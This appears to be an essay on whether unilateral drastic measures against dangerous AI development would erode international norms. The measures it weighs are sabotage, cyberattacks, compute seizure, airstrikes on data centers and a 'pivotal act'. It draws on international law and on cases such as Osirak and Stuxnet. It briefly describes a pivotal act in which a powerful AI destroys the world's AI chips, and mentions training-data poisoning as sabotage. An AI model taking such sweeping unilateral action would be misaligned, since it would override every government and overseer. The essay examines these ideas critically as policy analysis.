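# Whether unilateral drastic actions for AI safety would erode restraining norms

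## Which drastic actions are proposed, and which norms forbid them?

Some researchers and security analysts believe that advanced AI could become dangerous enough to justify breaking rules that normally restrain governments and companies. Suppose one state's intelligence services conclude that a rival is a few months from completing an AI that nobody will be able to control, and they know which data center is training it. Diplomacy has failed, and the government starts planning an air raid. If the intelligence is right, the raid might save a great many lives, perhaps everyone's. But it would also be an attack on a country that has attacked no one, and other governments could later cite it to justify bombing whatever they said was a grave threat.

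People with government experience now seriously discuss strikes on data centers. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported that Jacob Stokes had called for the United States to begin preparing for strikes on Chinese data centers. Such plans attract people because the feared loss is so large and because they believe the chance to prevent it will soon pass. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, argue that building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people) any time soon would by default lead to loss of control, probably ending in human extinction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, add that a rival could dictate terms to everyone else if it kept control of such a system.

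A drastic action is an extraordinary coercive measure, justified by AI risk, that breaks a rule that normally binds whoever takes it. It is unilateral when one state, company or group decides on it without authority from those the rule protects or from a body they accept.

### From sabotage to the pivotal act

The mildest of these measures is covert sabotage by one state's intelligence service against another state's AI developers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a bribed or blackmailed insider might tamper with the training data, or hackers might quietly degrade the training run, so that the finished model performs worse than expected. The norm against this is non-intervention, which forbids states to meddle in one another's affairs. Between states, the rule rests on custom, meaning law that grows out of what states do in the belief that the law requires or permits it. Article 2(7)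 of the United Nations Charter is sometimes cited as its source, but that article restricts the United Nations itself.

How much the rule forbids is unclear. In *Attacking Big Data* (Lieber Institute, 2024), the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen say that an act breaks it only if the act is coercive and the coercion bears on something a state is entitled to decide for itself. Poisoning China's training data to dictate Chinese policy might meet both conditions. A carefully limited operation that only slowed China's AI work might, in their view, break no rule of international law. The National's account of the law on cyber operations (2026) is stricter, and treats even espionage and data theft as illegal violations of sovereignty. If Corn and Jensen are right, the mildest sabotage violates at most an unwritten expectation that states leave each other's research alone in peacetime.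 That expectation doesn't look strong. Corn and Jensen recount that in the early 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union acquire doctored software, which eventually led to a major pipeline disaster.

An open cyberattack goes further, because the victim can see the damage. It might target a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant. Such an attack may count as a use of force, which the law treats far more severely than meddling, but states have never agreed on where the line falls. Corn and Jensen place the vast majority of cyber operations below it. They note that many people think Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, was a use of force, but that no state has said so. A UN working group negotiated over the rules for five years and ended by reaffirming the existing ones. According to The National, after objections the group dropped a sentence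 from its report that would have clarified when a cyber operation counts as force. The distinction matters because a state that suffers an unlawful act short of force has no right to respond with military force.

Forced seizure of compute, the chips and data centers that train and run AI systems, is different because a government would most likely carry it out against a company under its own laws. Domestic law on property and due process protects the owner. Officials need legal authority to take the property, the owner can contest the taking before an independent judge, and in most legal systems the state has to pay. In the United States these protections come from the Fifth Amendment. Not every compulsory transfer violates them. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss, and oppose, a proposed American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence that would channel chips to a single site under the Defense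 Production Act, a statute that lets the president direct industry for national defense. A seizure becomes a drastic action when officials go beyond what a statute allows or deny the owners access to the courts, and emergency powers can make it hard to tell when that has happened. Taking chips by force from another country's territory is a clearer case, because it is an armed raid.

An airstrike on a data center is the clearest breach, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars members from the "threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, with strikes on data centers as a late resort. Because the article also covers threats, a standing promise to bomb data centers could violate it even if no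 strike took place.

States have attacked data centers this year, though not out of fear of AI. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli attacks on Iran. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers of the Russian company Yandex in October, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own. During a war, lawyers ask whether the building serves the enemy's military and how much the attack will harm civilians. The imagined raid on the rival's data center would start the fighting, so lawyers would first have to ask whether the attacker may use force at all.

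A pivotal act would go further than an airstrike. It is a single act, usually imagined as done with a powerful AI, that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. Either a state or a company could attempt one. A common illustration is an AI that destroys the world's advanced AI chips. Among government plans, the closest is a scenario that Barnett and Scher call the US National Project, in which Washington races to build advanced AI and then takes unilateral control of AI development worldwide. They list breaking international norms among its drawbacks. The norms broken by a pivotal act would depend on the method. Physical destruction by a state is force, hacking may be unlawful intervention, and a company doing either would be committing crimes in dozens of countries. Any version would also set aside the sovereign equality of states, the first principle in Article 2 of the Charter, because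 one actor would be deciding for all the others.

### Self-defense, and how early it may begin

A government that bombed a rival's data center would almost certainly claim self-defense, because it would have few other legal justifications. Corn and Jensen list only three exceptions to the ban on force: the target state's consent, authorization by the UN Security Council, and self-defense against an actual or imminent armed attack.

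Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Some eminent lawyers read those words literally and hold that a state may not use force in self-defense until it has suffered an attack. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of the Use of Force in International Law*, names Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup among them. They worry that a looser reading would replace a clear limit with a vague one and let states bypass the Security Council. On the literal reading, the data center raid is illegal.

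Lawyers who would allow a state to act somewhat earlier usually cite the *Caroline* incident. On December 29, 1837, Canadian militia under British authority crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying rebels against the Canadian government. The raid probably killed one American. In 1842, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster and the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, agreed that such a raid required a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". This standard is the source of the imminence test, under which a state may strike first, with proportionate force, when an attack is about to happen.

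The incident is an odd foundation for that test. Waxman (2018), in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, notes that the rebels had already occupied a piece of Canadian territory and had been shelling the mainland from it for weeks, so the militia were answering an attack in progress. Green, in *Docking the Caroline*, reports that a number of scholars have questioned the episode's relevance to present law. States and lawyers still cite it. A formula agreed to calm one border dispute has become a general rule about striking first, which is a fair example of later actors using a precedent in ways its makers did not plan.

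The test of imminence distinguishes preemptive force from preventive force, which everyday speech often treats as the same thing. Preemptive force answers an attack that the defender believes is imminent, while preventive force answers a danger that may arise later. *Preemptive and Preventive War* (Barnes and Stoll, 2007) gives a Cold War example of each. If Washington had decoded a Soviet order for a nuclear first strike and hit the Soviet Union before the missiles left, that would have been preemption. It would have been prevention if American leaders had attacked only because they had concluded that the Soviet Union would attack someday and could do much more damage in a few years than it could at the time.

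On the usual view, preemption can be lawful but unilateral prevention cannot, largely because of the evidence behind each. A state that preempts an attack can later show others an order it intercepted, while a preventive attack rests on a chain of estimates. In Barnes and Stoll's example, if there is a 0.6 chance that a state is developing a weapon of mass destruction, and a 0.3 chance that it would use the weapon against the United States or its interests, the chance of both is 0.18, and other governments making the same calculation will be reluctant to endorse an attack. A raid on an AI project would need a longer chain of estimates, because the attacker would have to judge that the rival is close to a dangerous system, that the system would be beyond control, and that no less drastic remedy will turn up in the meantime.

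The imagined raid is preventive, because the rival has ordered no attack and may not want one. Corn and Jensen similarly think China's actual AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States.

Some have tried to loosen the rule. The Bush administration declared in its 2002 strategy, which Barnes and Stoll quote, that "we must adapt the concept of imminent threat" to new kinds of adversary. Thomas Oakley, a retired military lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026) that the *Caroline* standard was always about necessity, with imminence as one consideration within it. In his view, a state may use force if an adversary threatens or commits an armed attack or something tantamount to one, if the alternatives have failed or are impracticable, and if competent intelligence indicates that force is needed now. On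 this reading, a closing window of opportunity to act can justify force well before any attack is imminent.

That fits only half of the AI case. When Oakley counts a weapons program toward the first condition, the state building the weapons has both the capability and the intent to use them. A laboratory that loses control of its AI by mistake has no such intent, and its own country would be among the victims. Oakley's argument therefore gives more support to a government that fears domination by a rival than to one that fears an accident, although many of the people most concerned about AI worry about an accident.

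### Acting alone and acting with authority

Preventive force can be lawful if the UN Security Council authorizes it. Under Articles 39 and 42 of the UN Charter, the Council may identify a threat to the peace and authorize military action against it, even if no attack is imminent. In 2004, a high-level UN panel rejected giving individual states the same freedom. It wrote that accepting unilateral prevention posed too great a risk to global order, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all," and that governments with good evidence for preventive action should bring it to the Council.

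The Council cannot approve force in the cases that matter most for AI. Approval takes nine of fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members vetoes it, and both the United States and China are permanent members. The panel argued that if a threat is not imminent, a government that fails to win approval by definition has time to try persuasion, deterrence and containment, and then to reconsider force. Someone who believes that a single training run could pass the point of no return will not accept that a threat that is not imminent always leaves that time. A group of allies cannot supply the missing approval either, because Article 53 requires regional organizations to get the Council's authorization before they take enforcement action.

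A treaty can also authorize drastic action, because a state can consent to it in advance. Barnett and Scher favor an international agreement to halt frontier AI development, with the technical and legal means to monitor data centers and enforce restrictions on them. An inspector who shut down a cluster of chips under such an agreement would break no rule, even though a saboteur might shut it down in the same way. Within a country, a court can play a similar role by ruling on a seizure before the government carries it out.

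### Illegality and erosion

None of this shows whether a drastic action would weaken the rules for everyone. A restraining norm is a shared rule, legal or not, that holds actors back because they expect others to keep it and to object to breaches. It erodes when there is a lasting decline in compliance, in objections to breaches, or in the belief that the rule is binding. An act can be illegal or wrong without causing such a decline. If every other government condemned a raid and none repeated it, the ban on force might stay as strong as it was or become slightly stronger. A lawful act could also erode a norm. If Corn and Jensen are right about the law, an act of sabotage could be lawful and still lead other intelligence services to believe that AI laboratories are acceptable targets.

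The claim that an action erodes a norm compares what others do afterwards with what they would have done anyway. Iran did not need a theory of AI risk to attack Amazon's data centers, and a government determined to bomb its neighbor can usually find a pretext. A precedent is a past act, together with the reason given for it, that later actors can cite or imitate. The harm it does is the expected harm from later acts that would not have happened without it. The question is whether a unilateral drastic action for AI safety would do harm in this way, and whether that harm would be large enough to matter when weighed against the harm the action was meant to prevent.

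## How can one act weaken a norm for everyone?

A raid on one data center could weaken the UN Charter's ban on force through other governments' reactions, even though the Charter's text would stay the same. Those governments might come to accept a new legal rule, reuse the attacker's excuse, or lose confidence that their rivals will refrain from using force. They might also ignore the attacker's objections to the next raid.

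### How a breach can change the law or confirm it

Much international law is custom, and states can change custom by breaking it. A new custom requires both a settled practice and a belief that the practice is legal, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. A state that wants a new rule often has to violate the old one first and hope that others accept its legal reasons. Glaving (2011), in *Can Great Powers Change Fundamental Norms?*, divides the process into five phases: a challenge to the norm, the immediate reactions, a tipping point, a cascade of followers, and the new norm's adoption into institutions. Glaving applied this scheme to two claims that the Bush administration made after September 11, 2001. The claim that a state may use force in self-defense against countries harboring terrorists succeeded, but the claim to preventive force, which accompanied the Iraq war, failed.

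One act only begins this process, and a handful of supporters may not be enough to complete it. In *Assessing Claims of a New Doctrine of Pre-Emptive War*, Gathii (2005) examined what states had done and said since 2002, when the leaders of six countries, including the United States and Russia, were advocating early strikes. Gathii concluded that the law had not changed. A small group of states can't quickly make a new rule without very widespread and representative participation, and it can't make one over other states' protests. The ban on force is especially hard to change because lawyers commonly class it as *jus cogens*, a rule so basic that no state may opt out of it.

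Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over its support for the contra rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbors. The United States claimed to be defending Nicaragua's neighbors against armed attack. Before judging that defense in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the Court had to establish whether a customary ban on force existed, given how often states had used force since 1945. It held in paragraph 186 that a customary rule doesn't require perfect compliance, as long as states generally follow it and departures are generally treated as breaches. It added that when a state appears to break a rule but defends itself by citing an exception within that rule, its defense serves "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the defense is valid.

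A man caught in someone else's house who says the owner invited him concedes that people may not walk in uninvited. In the same way, a government that justifies an attack as self-defense concedes that it would otherwise have had no right to attack.

In paragraph 207, the Court itself recognized one limit to this argument. If a state relies on a new right or an unprecedented exception, and other states share the idea in principle, custom may begin to change. The Court found no such claim in Nicaragua's case. American officials had given political reasons for intervening in other countries, such as a country's ideology or the level of its armaments, but the United States had relied only on collective self-defense as a legal justification. A government that bombed a data center and announced a right to destroy dangerous AI wherever it appears would be making the kind of claim the Court did not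 find in 1986.

A cautious government would claim an existing exception rather than a new right, by saying that an AI system due in six months amounts to an imminent attack. By the logic of paragraph 186, appealing to an exception confirms the ban. But if other governments accept that reading of "imminent", the exception grows and the ban forbids less than it did before. That logic also depends on other states usually calling a breach a breach. If they stay silent because they fear the attacker or are quietly pleased, nobody challenges the attacker's excuse. Covert sabotage that is never admitted does not confirm the ban at all, because the saboteur never appeals to an exception.

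The Court was mainly deciding how to identify a legal rule, not predicting what governments would do next. A neighboring country that saw the bombers fly over won't feel much safer because the attacker claimed self-defense under Article 51.

### Excuses, expectations and objections

A government that plans an attack has to justify it to allies, legislators and its own officials, which is easier if someone has already used the same justification and got away with it. The later user may be insincere or have little in common with the first. In 2005, UN members adopted the Responsibility to Protect, the principle that other states must step in, through the Security Council, when a government fails to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes. Three years later, Russia invaded Georgia and used this existing principle to present the invasion as protection. The justification persuaded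 few people, and *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) recounts how other governments replied that it misapplied the principle.

One act can change what governments expect of each other, even if nobody offers an argument for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that restraint is worth 10 to a government if its rival also holds back and −20 if the rival strikes, while abandoning restraint is worth 0 either way. If the government thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival will hold back, restraint is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so it holds back too. If a raid elsewhere lowers that estimate to 60%, restraint is worth −2. The government might then prepare to strike first, although nobody has attacked it and its opinion of the law is unchanged.

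Submarine warfare is a case where one side's restraint depended on the other's. The London Protocol of 1936 restricted attacks on merchant ships, and American submarines had instructions to comply. After Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered them to wage unrestricted warfare as a reprisal.

That order later somewhat weakened the United States' standing to object. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted the German admiral Karl Dönitz on other grounds, but it declined to base his sentence on his breaches of submarine law, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz testified that the United States had fought the same way in the Pacific.

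A norm depends on states objecting when it is broken, so it weakens most when the state that breaks it is also the one that usually enforces it. A state can lose standing to object even without breaking the norm in question. The United States threatened whaling countries with sanctions over commercial whaling. According to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, those countries called the Americans hypocrites for eating so much meat and doing so little about the climate, and the charge helped them to reject the whaling ban altogether. Other states can still object after the enforcer breaks a norm. If the United States carried out a raid, Brazil or India could still condemn a later Russian raid, though neither has the United States' means of punishing one.

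### What happens to norms under challenge

Political scientists disagree about how often any of this destroys a norm. In *Why Some Norms Disappear?* (2012), Panke and Petersohn argue that erosion begins when states break a norm and nobody punishes them. Their examples of norms that disappeared include those against mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare. In *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), they used six case studies to examine why some norms die and others only become narrower. They found that a challenge tends to succeed when the challengers are stronger than the norm's defenders. If it succeeds, a precise norm in changing surroundings dies because it can't be reinterpreted to fit, while a vague norm in stable surroundings survives with a narrower scope.

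The ban on force has a fairly precise core and a vague exception for self-defense. If Panke and Petersohn are right, a powerful state that bombed AI projects would probably narrow the ban without ending it, at least while the rest of the international order remained stable.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think that the kind of dispute matters more than the number of breaches. States may argue about a norm's application, meaning whether it covers a situation and what it then requires, or about its validity, meaning whether anyone should be bound by it at all. Disputes over application are routine and often useful, because nobody who drafts a rule can foresee every case. When a tropical storm struck Myanmar in 2008 and the ruling junta refused foreign help, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, proposed invoking the Responsibility to Protect. Other governments refused. The argument clarified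 that the principle did not cover natural disasters unless the government itself was responsible for mass harm to its people.

The International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, and the practice had stopped by the end of the decade. At first, governments argued about the exemptions, such as whether Japan's scientific whaling was genuine. During the 1990s they began to argue about the ban itself. Its supporters had justified it as a temporary measure while scientists worked out how many whales were left, but they kept blocking proposals to lift it after some populations proved not to be endangered. Whaling countries came to see the ban as foreigners telling them what to eat. They also copied the anti-whaling side, which had won its majority by bringing new countries into the Commission. Japan recruited members of its own, and in 2006 the pro-whaling states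 passed their first resolution since the moratorium.

Yet compliance with the norm against commercial whaling did not collapse. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Iceland in 2006, but together they took only 516 minke whales in 2012. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann concluded that the norm had lost validity but that states still mostly complied with it, and warned that it might still decay. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling, which suggests the warning was sound.

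*International Norm Disputes* (2023), by the same research group, extended the comparison to six norms by adding those on torture, the duty to prosecute international crimes, privateering and the slave trade. Norms again tended to weaken when challengers attacked their core claims, and to stay robust when the dispute was about application and did not become permanent. In the modern cases, governments turned against a norm when they thought the institutions behind it were procedurally unfair. In the two historical cases, the deciding factor was the challengers' power.

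The findings rest on only six cases, and the two kinds of dispute are easier to tell apart afterwards than at the time. A government that claims self-defense for every attack is formally arguing about how the norm applies, though after many attacks few people would describe it that way. Still, the findings suggest that one raid defended as a hard case of self-defense should damage the norm less than a standing doctrine of raids. The finding about fairness is less reassuring if the attacker is a permanent member of the Security Council, since it could veto any resolution against itself.

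Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, reject the idea of norm death. They re-examine four norms that were said to have died, those on mercenaries, submarine warfare, torture and declarations of war, and find that each became obsolete, was replaced or changed form. They argue that a norm can survive a great deal of non-compliance because it belongs to a larger structure of norms that helps support it, and that scholars who study one norm at a time and judge it by compliance mistake a period of violations for the norm's death.

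This is good evidence against the fear that a single raid would end the ban on force. It is much weaker evidence against erosion, because a norm can survive in a modified form that permits things it used to forbid. If the modified norm allows governments to bomb laboratories, it will do little to protect the people inside. Part of the disagreement is also about what a norm's "strength" means. According to *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), scholars reach competing conclusions about a norm's strength depending on whether they look at its legal form, at compliance or at agreement among states.

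### The case that precedents are only cover

A skeptic can accept that governments constantly talk about precedent but deny that it affects what they do. Goldsmith and Posner (1999) argue in *A Theory of Customary International Law* that states appear to obey custom only while it serves their interests, and not from any sense of moral or legal obligation. Posner and Goldsmith (2000) explain in *Moral and Legal Rhetoric in International Relations* why governments still use the language of law. Even if nobody feels obliged, it helps them deflect suspicion that they are unstable or hostile, and coordinate when both sides would gain.

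If that is how governments work, they look for precedents only after deciding to attack. A government decides to attack because it wants something, has the means to get it and thinks it can withstand the retaliation. Its lawyers can then find a precedent somewhere in history. Even if nobody had ever bombed a data center, they could cite an attack on a reactor, a pipeline or a steamer on the Niagara River. With so many precedents available, one more adds almost nothing. If a later attacker cited the raid, that would not prove the raid had influenced it, because a government with no respect for precedent would cite it too. The restraints that work are incapacity and fear. Most states could not destroy a Chinese or American data center, and the few that could have good reason to fear retaliation. A raid justified by AI risk changes neither fact. The skeptic concludes that the raid would do almost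 no harm as a precedent, and that a government should judge it by its direct consequences alone.

This argument seriously weakens the claim that governments obey law out of reverence for it, but it does less to weaken a theory of precedent that also starts from self-interest. Verdier and Voeten (2014), in *Precedent, Compliance, and Change in Customary International Law*, argue that a state may obey a customary rule because it values the rule and knows that its own breach could help to undermine it. They think reciprocity, retaliation and reputation do not enforce custom well. Meyer (2015), in *How Different Are Treaties and Modern Customary International Law?*, describes the worry about precedent as making up for this weak enforcement.

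The theory holds only if governments think ahead. Ohlin (2015), in *Precedent and Custom*, points out that a short-sighted state will take an immediate benefit and ignore the burden that follows. This weakness matters for AI because a government that expects the contest to be settled within a year has little reason to care about the state of the law in ten years.

An excuse can affect behavior even if it is only cover. If a respectable excuse gets an attacker the use of an ally's airbase, or lighter sanctions, then a precedent that makes the excuse respectable also makes attacking easier. Most governments would decide the same way regardless, because they are either determined to attack or far from doing so, but the precedent matters for undecided governments. So the skeptic may be right about most attacks and still be wrong about enough of them to matter.

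Some of the skeptics' evidence is thin. Michael Scharf reports the criticism that Goldsmith and Posner, in their later case studies, largely guess at the part law played. To fill the gap, Scharf questioned the ten living former Legal Advisers of the US State Department about law's influence on policy. Unlike most scholars, they were present when decisions were made, but few lawyers will say that their own advice made no difference.

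Timing provides less biased evidence of whether a precedent matters. If it does, similar acts should become more common after it among governments that had not already made their plans. *How Does Customary International Law Change?*, also by Verdier and Voeten, tests their theory on the rule that protects states from lawsuits in other states' courts. They collected data on whether and when each of 121 states changed its position. Drastic acts are much rarer than lawsuits, so any similar test of raids would rest on a handful of cases.

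Wording can help show that a precedent influenced a later government if that government does more than borrow a phrase. Suppose the first attacker claimed a right to hit only unmanned data centers, after a public warning. If the next attacker also issued a warning and spared staffed buildings, the precedent would have shaped its conduct rather than merely provided cover. Changed votes can also show that a norm has weakened. A state that condemned the first raid but abstained on a similar second one has lowered its objection, provided that its alliances and trade had not changed in the meantime.

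The most persuasive evidence would show a government doing something it had previously been deterred from doing. For example, records might show that ministers shelved a plan because an ally would not cooperate, then revived it when the first raid changed the ally's mind. Such records usually stay secret for decades.

Public statements can also hide erosion, so a researcher who counts only speeches and votes can miss it. Petersohn's *The Anti-mercenary norm and the Market for Combat Force* describes a growing trade in combat services since 2013, although nobody has revised the norm against mercenaries. Petersohn argues that after the violation, both violators and compliers had an interest in keeping up a façade of compliance.

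### Putting the precedent into the calculation

A simple model shows how much depends on the answer. Someone who weighs a drastic action only by lives lost and saved should go ahead only if

p × H > D + N × Δq × L

Here H is the harm the act is meant to avert, p is the chance that it does avert it, and D is the direct harm the act causes. N is the number of later occasions on which someone might commit a similar wrongful act, Δq is how much the precedent adds to the chance of such an act on each occasion, and L is the harm each such act would do. The precedent cost is N × Δq × L.

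Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI disaster would kill 1,000,000 people and that the raid to prevent it, with the fighting that follows, would kill 20,000. If the raid sets no precedent, it is worth doing once p exceeds 20,000 / 1,000,000, or 2%. Now suppose that the raid adds 0.05 to the chance of a wrongful attack on each of 12 later occasions, and that each such attack would kill 100,000 people. The precedent then leads to 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 extra attacks on average, or 60,000 expected deaths. This raises the total expected deaths from the raid to 80,000 and the required p to 8%.

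Whether the fourfold increase changes the decision depends on p, which is estimated by multiplying guesses. If there is a 20% chance that the disaster is coming and can't be stopped by milder means, and a 40% chance that the raid would stop it, then p is 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, exactly at the threshold. Someone who put p at 50% would go ahead under either calculation, and someone who put it at 1% wouldn't go ahead under either. If human extinction were at stake, H would be thousands of times larger and the required p would shrink accordingly.

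The skeptic and the believer in precedent disagree mainly about Δq. With the other numbers held fixed, every 0.01 added to Δq means 12,000 more expected deaths and raises the required p by 1.2 percentage points. If the skeptic is right, Δq is about zero and the required p returns to 2%. Δq could even be negative if other governments punished the raid severely enough to deter later attackers. At a Δq of −0.01, the required p would fall to 0.8%. An attacker can hardly use this deterrent effect to justify the raid in advance, because the effect depends on the attacker being punished.

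Δq is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because it compares the world after the raid with a world that nobody will observe. The chance of success, p, is nearly as hard, and the people estimating it will usually be those who want to act. Estimating N and L requires forecasting who will be tempted in future and what weapons they will have. Military planners can at least try to estimate D, though they have often misjudged how far a war would spread.

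The model also makes simplifications that shift its result in different directions. It treats all later occasions alike, although a precedent may fade with time or gain force each time somebody copies it. It leaves out any justified later attacks that the precedent encourages, which would count in the raid's favor. It also counts all deaths equally, whereas in Verdier and Voeten's theory a state holds back to protect a norm that it values for its own purposes. A government that reasoned this way would give little weight to later attacks on distant countries and would set its threshold for acting too low.

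## Did earlier preventive attacks lead others to attack or to claim the right?

Attacks on nuclear programs are the closest historical test of whether preventive force spreads. Rivals fear an unfinished reactor, like an unfinished AI, because of what it may do later, and Israel and the United States have repeatedly acted on that fear since 1981. If their attacks weakened the ban on force, governments' later behavior should show some sign of it. The attacker might strike again more readily, other governments might copy the attack or claim the same right, and states that condemned the first attack might stay quiet about a later one. Any of these could also happen for reasons unrelated to precedent.

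### Osirak, al-Kibar and Natanz

On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Iraq intended to make atomic bombs with it and that Israel had acted in self-defense. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, counts the raid as a classic preventive attack because any such bombs were years away. Israel struck on a Sunday evening, when it expected the staff to be at home, but according to Glaving, the raid killed a French technician at the site.

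Twelve days later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter, called on Israel to refrain from such attacks in future and said Iraq was entitled to redress. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were monitoring the reactor, so governments could condemn the raid without seeming to defend a secret weapons program. Even the United States voted in favor. Its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said Israel had failed to exhaust peaceful means, which left open whether a state that had exhausted them could attack.

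Despite strong criticism of the attack, the Council imposed no sanctions, and the United States only held back some fighter jets for about two months.

On September 6, 2007, Israel destroyed another unfinished reactor, near al-Kibar in northeastern Syria. This time hardly anyone objected. Glaving found that neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly discussed the strike, that every Arab state ignored it, and that even Iran, Syria's closest ally, said nothing. Only North Korea, which the CIA believed had helped to build the reactor, strongly condemned the attack. The silence continued after the CIA disclosed in April 2008 that the target was a reactor.

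The analysts Spector and Cohen, whom Glaving quotes, thought that states had become "more tolerant" of preventive force in the 26 years between the raids, though they did not think the silence after the second raid endorsed a right to attack secret nuclear sites. Glaving considers even that conclusion too drastic. Israel refused to confirm its involvement and imposed a seven-month news blackout. Syria first denied that Israel had attacked anything, then said that the target was an unused military building. Any government that wanted to object would have had to accuse Israel without an admission from it, on behalf of Syria, which denied most of the harm. Arab governments also distrusted Syria, which many people suspected of a role in the assassination of Rafic Hariri, Lebanon's former prime minister.

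This explains the first months better than the period after April 2008. By then the facts were public and governments still did not object, apparently because they minded the hidden reactor more than its bombing. Condemnation did weaken in this one case, but that doesn't show that Osirak caused the change, since the Council had condemned Osirak about as firmly as it could.

The third attack used Stuxnet, software widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings, and probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges before security researchers discovered it in 2010. Neither government has formally admitted responsibility. David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in 2012 that President Obama had worried that if the United States acknowledged using cyberweapons,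 other countries, terrorists or hackers could justify their own attacks. Obama continued the operation anyway, and evidently thought that acknowledging it would be more dangerous than carrying it out.

When attackers kept quiet, others had no official statement to cite as an excuse, but they could still learn the technique. In August 2012, hackers whom American officials linked to Iran wiped the data from tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. A leaked 2013 document from the US National Security Agency noted that Iran's own oil industry had suffered a similar attack four months earlier and that Iran had shown an ability to learn from what others did. This is some of the best evidence of copying in the history, and it involved no legal claim. But Iran seems to have copied the wiping attack, not Stuxnet, and if it wanted revenge, it didn't need a precedent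 to attack.

### The Bush doctrine and its audience

American leaders considered preventive war before 2002 and turned it down, partly because they feared setting a precedent. Silverstone (2009), in *Chinese Attitudes on Preventive War and the "Preemption Doctrine"*, describes how President Eisenhower refused his advisers' repeated requests to attack military sites in southern China in 1955. Eisenhower said it was often necessary to accept a military disadvantage to avoid being the aggressor. According to Silverstone, American leaders of the period also worried that if the United States broke the norm against preventive war, other states would be much more likely to start wars and call them self-defense.

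The Bush administration took the opposite view in its National Security Strategy of September 2002, which argued for striking terrorists and hostile states first, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The administration called this preemption. Keller and Mitchell, in *Preemption, Prevention, Prevarication*, point out that most of what it had in mind was prevention, and that using the two words almost interchangeably let officials use the greater acceptance of preemption to defend prevention. The administration also foresaw that other nations might imitate it. Silverstone notes that the strategy warned them not to use preemption "as a pretext for aggression". The administration reaffirmed the doctrine in 2006.

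In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, whose supposed stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons turned out not to exist. The invasion is an awkward legal precedent for preventive war because, as Bordelon notes in the *Chapman Law Review*, the United States also justified it by citing earlier Security Council resolutions on Iraq. Lawyers could therefore treat it as a dispute about what those resolutions allowed. But foreign governments had heard a year of speeches about gathering threats, and they responded mostly to those.

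Glaving's thesis is the most systematic study of those answers. It traced Bush's statements and other states' reactions, mainly at the UN, and set a demanding test for whether a new norm had reached its tipping point. At least a third of the world's states had to support the norm, and the supporters had to include great powers, international and regional organizations, and vulnerable states that might themselves become targets. The claim to preventive force never came close to meeting that test. France, Russia and China opposed it, as did close partners of the United States such as Canada, Mexico and Germany. Bush kept asserting a right to preventive force but backed away from the claim that the United States could exercise it alone. Almost every state had supported the war in Afghanistan less than two years earlier, so American power alone can't explain what other governments accepted.

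The opposition also changed the European Union's security strategy. Gathii recounts that an early draft, written in 2003, listed preemption as a possible defense measure. France and Germany had the word removed, and the final version used the term "preventive engagement", which meant diplomacy and negotiation.

Several governments began to talk about striking first. Australia's prime minister, John Howard, said in June 2002 that he would authorize a strike if he had evidence that someone was about to attack Australia. After bombers killed many Australians in Bali that October, he called for changes to international law and suggested that Australia might strike terrorists in neighboring countries. Malaysia's prime minister replied that his country would treat such a strike as an attempt to wage war. Howard later assured the neighbors that Australia did not intend to attack them.

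Many of the statements that sound like copies of the Bush doctrine were more modest. France's military program for 2003 to 2008 left open preemptive action, but only against an "explicit and confirmed threat", and France's 2008 strategy expressly rejected preventive war. Japan claimed a right to strike if it had firm intelligence that North Korea was about to launch missiles, and Taiwan made a similar claim about an attack from China. Glaving points out that these governments kept to the old *Caroline* standard of imminence. Counting them as followers of the Bush doctrine would therefore overstate how much other states imitated it.

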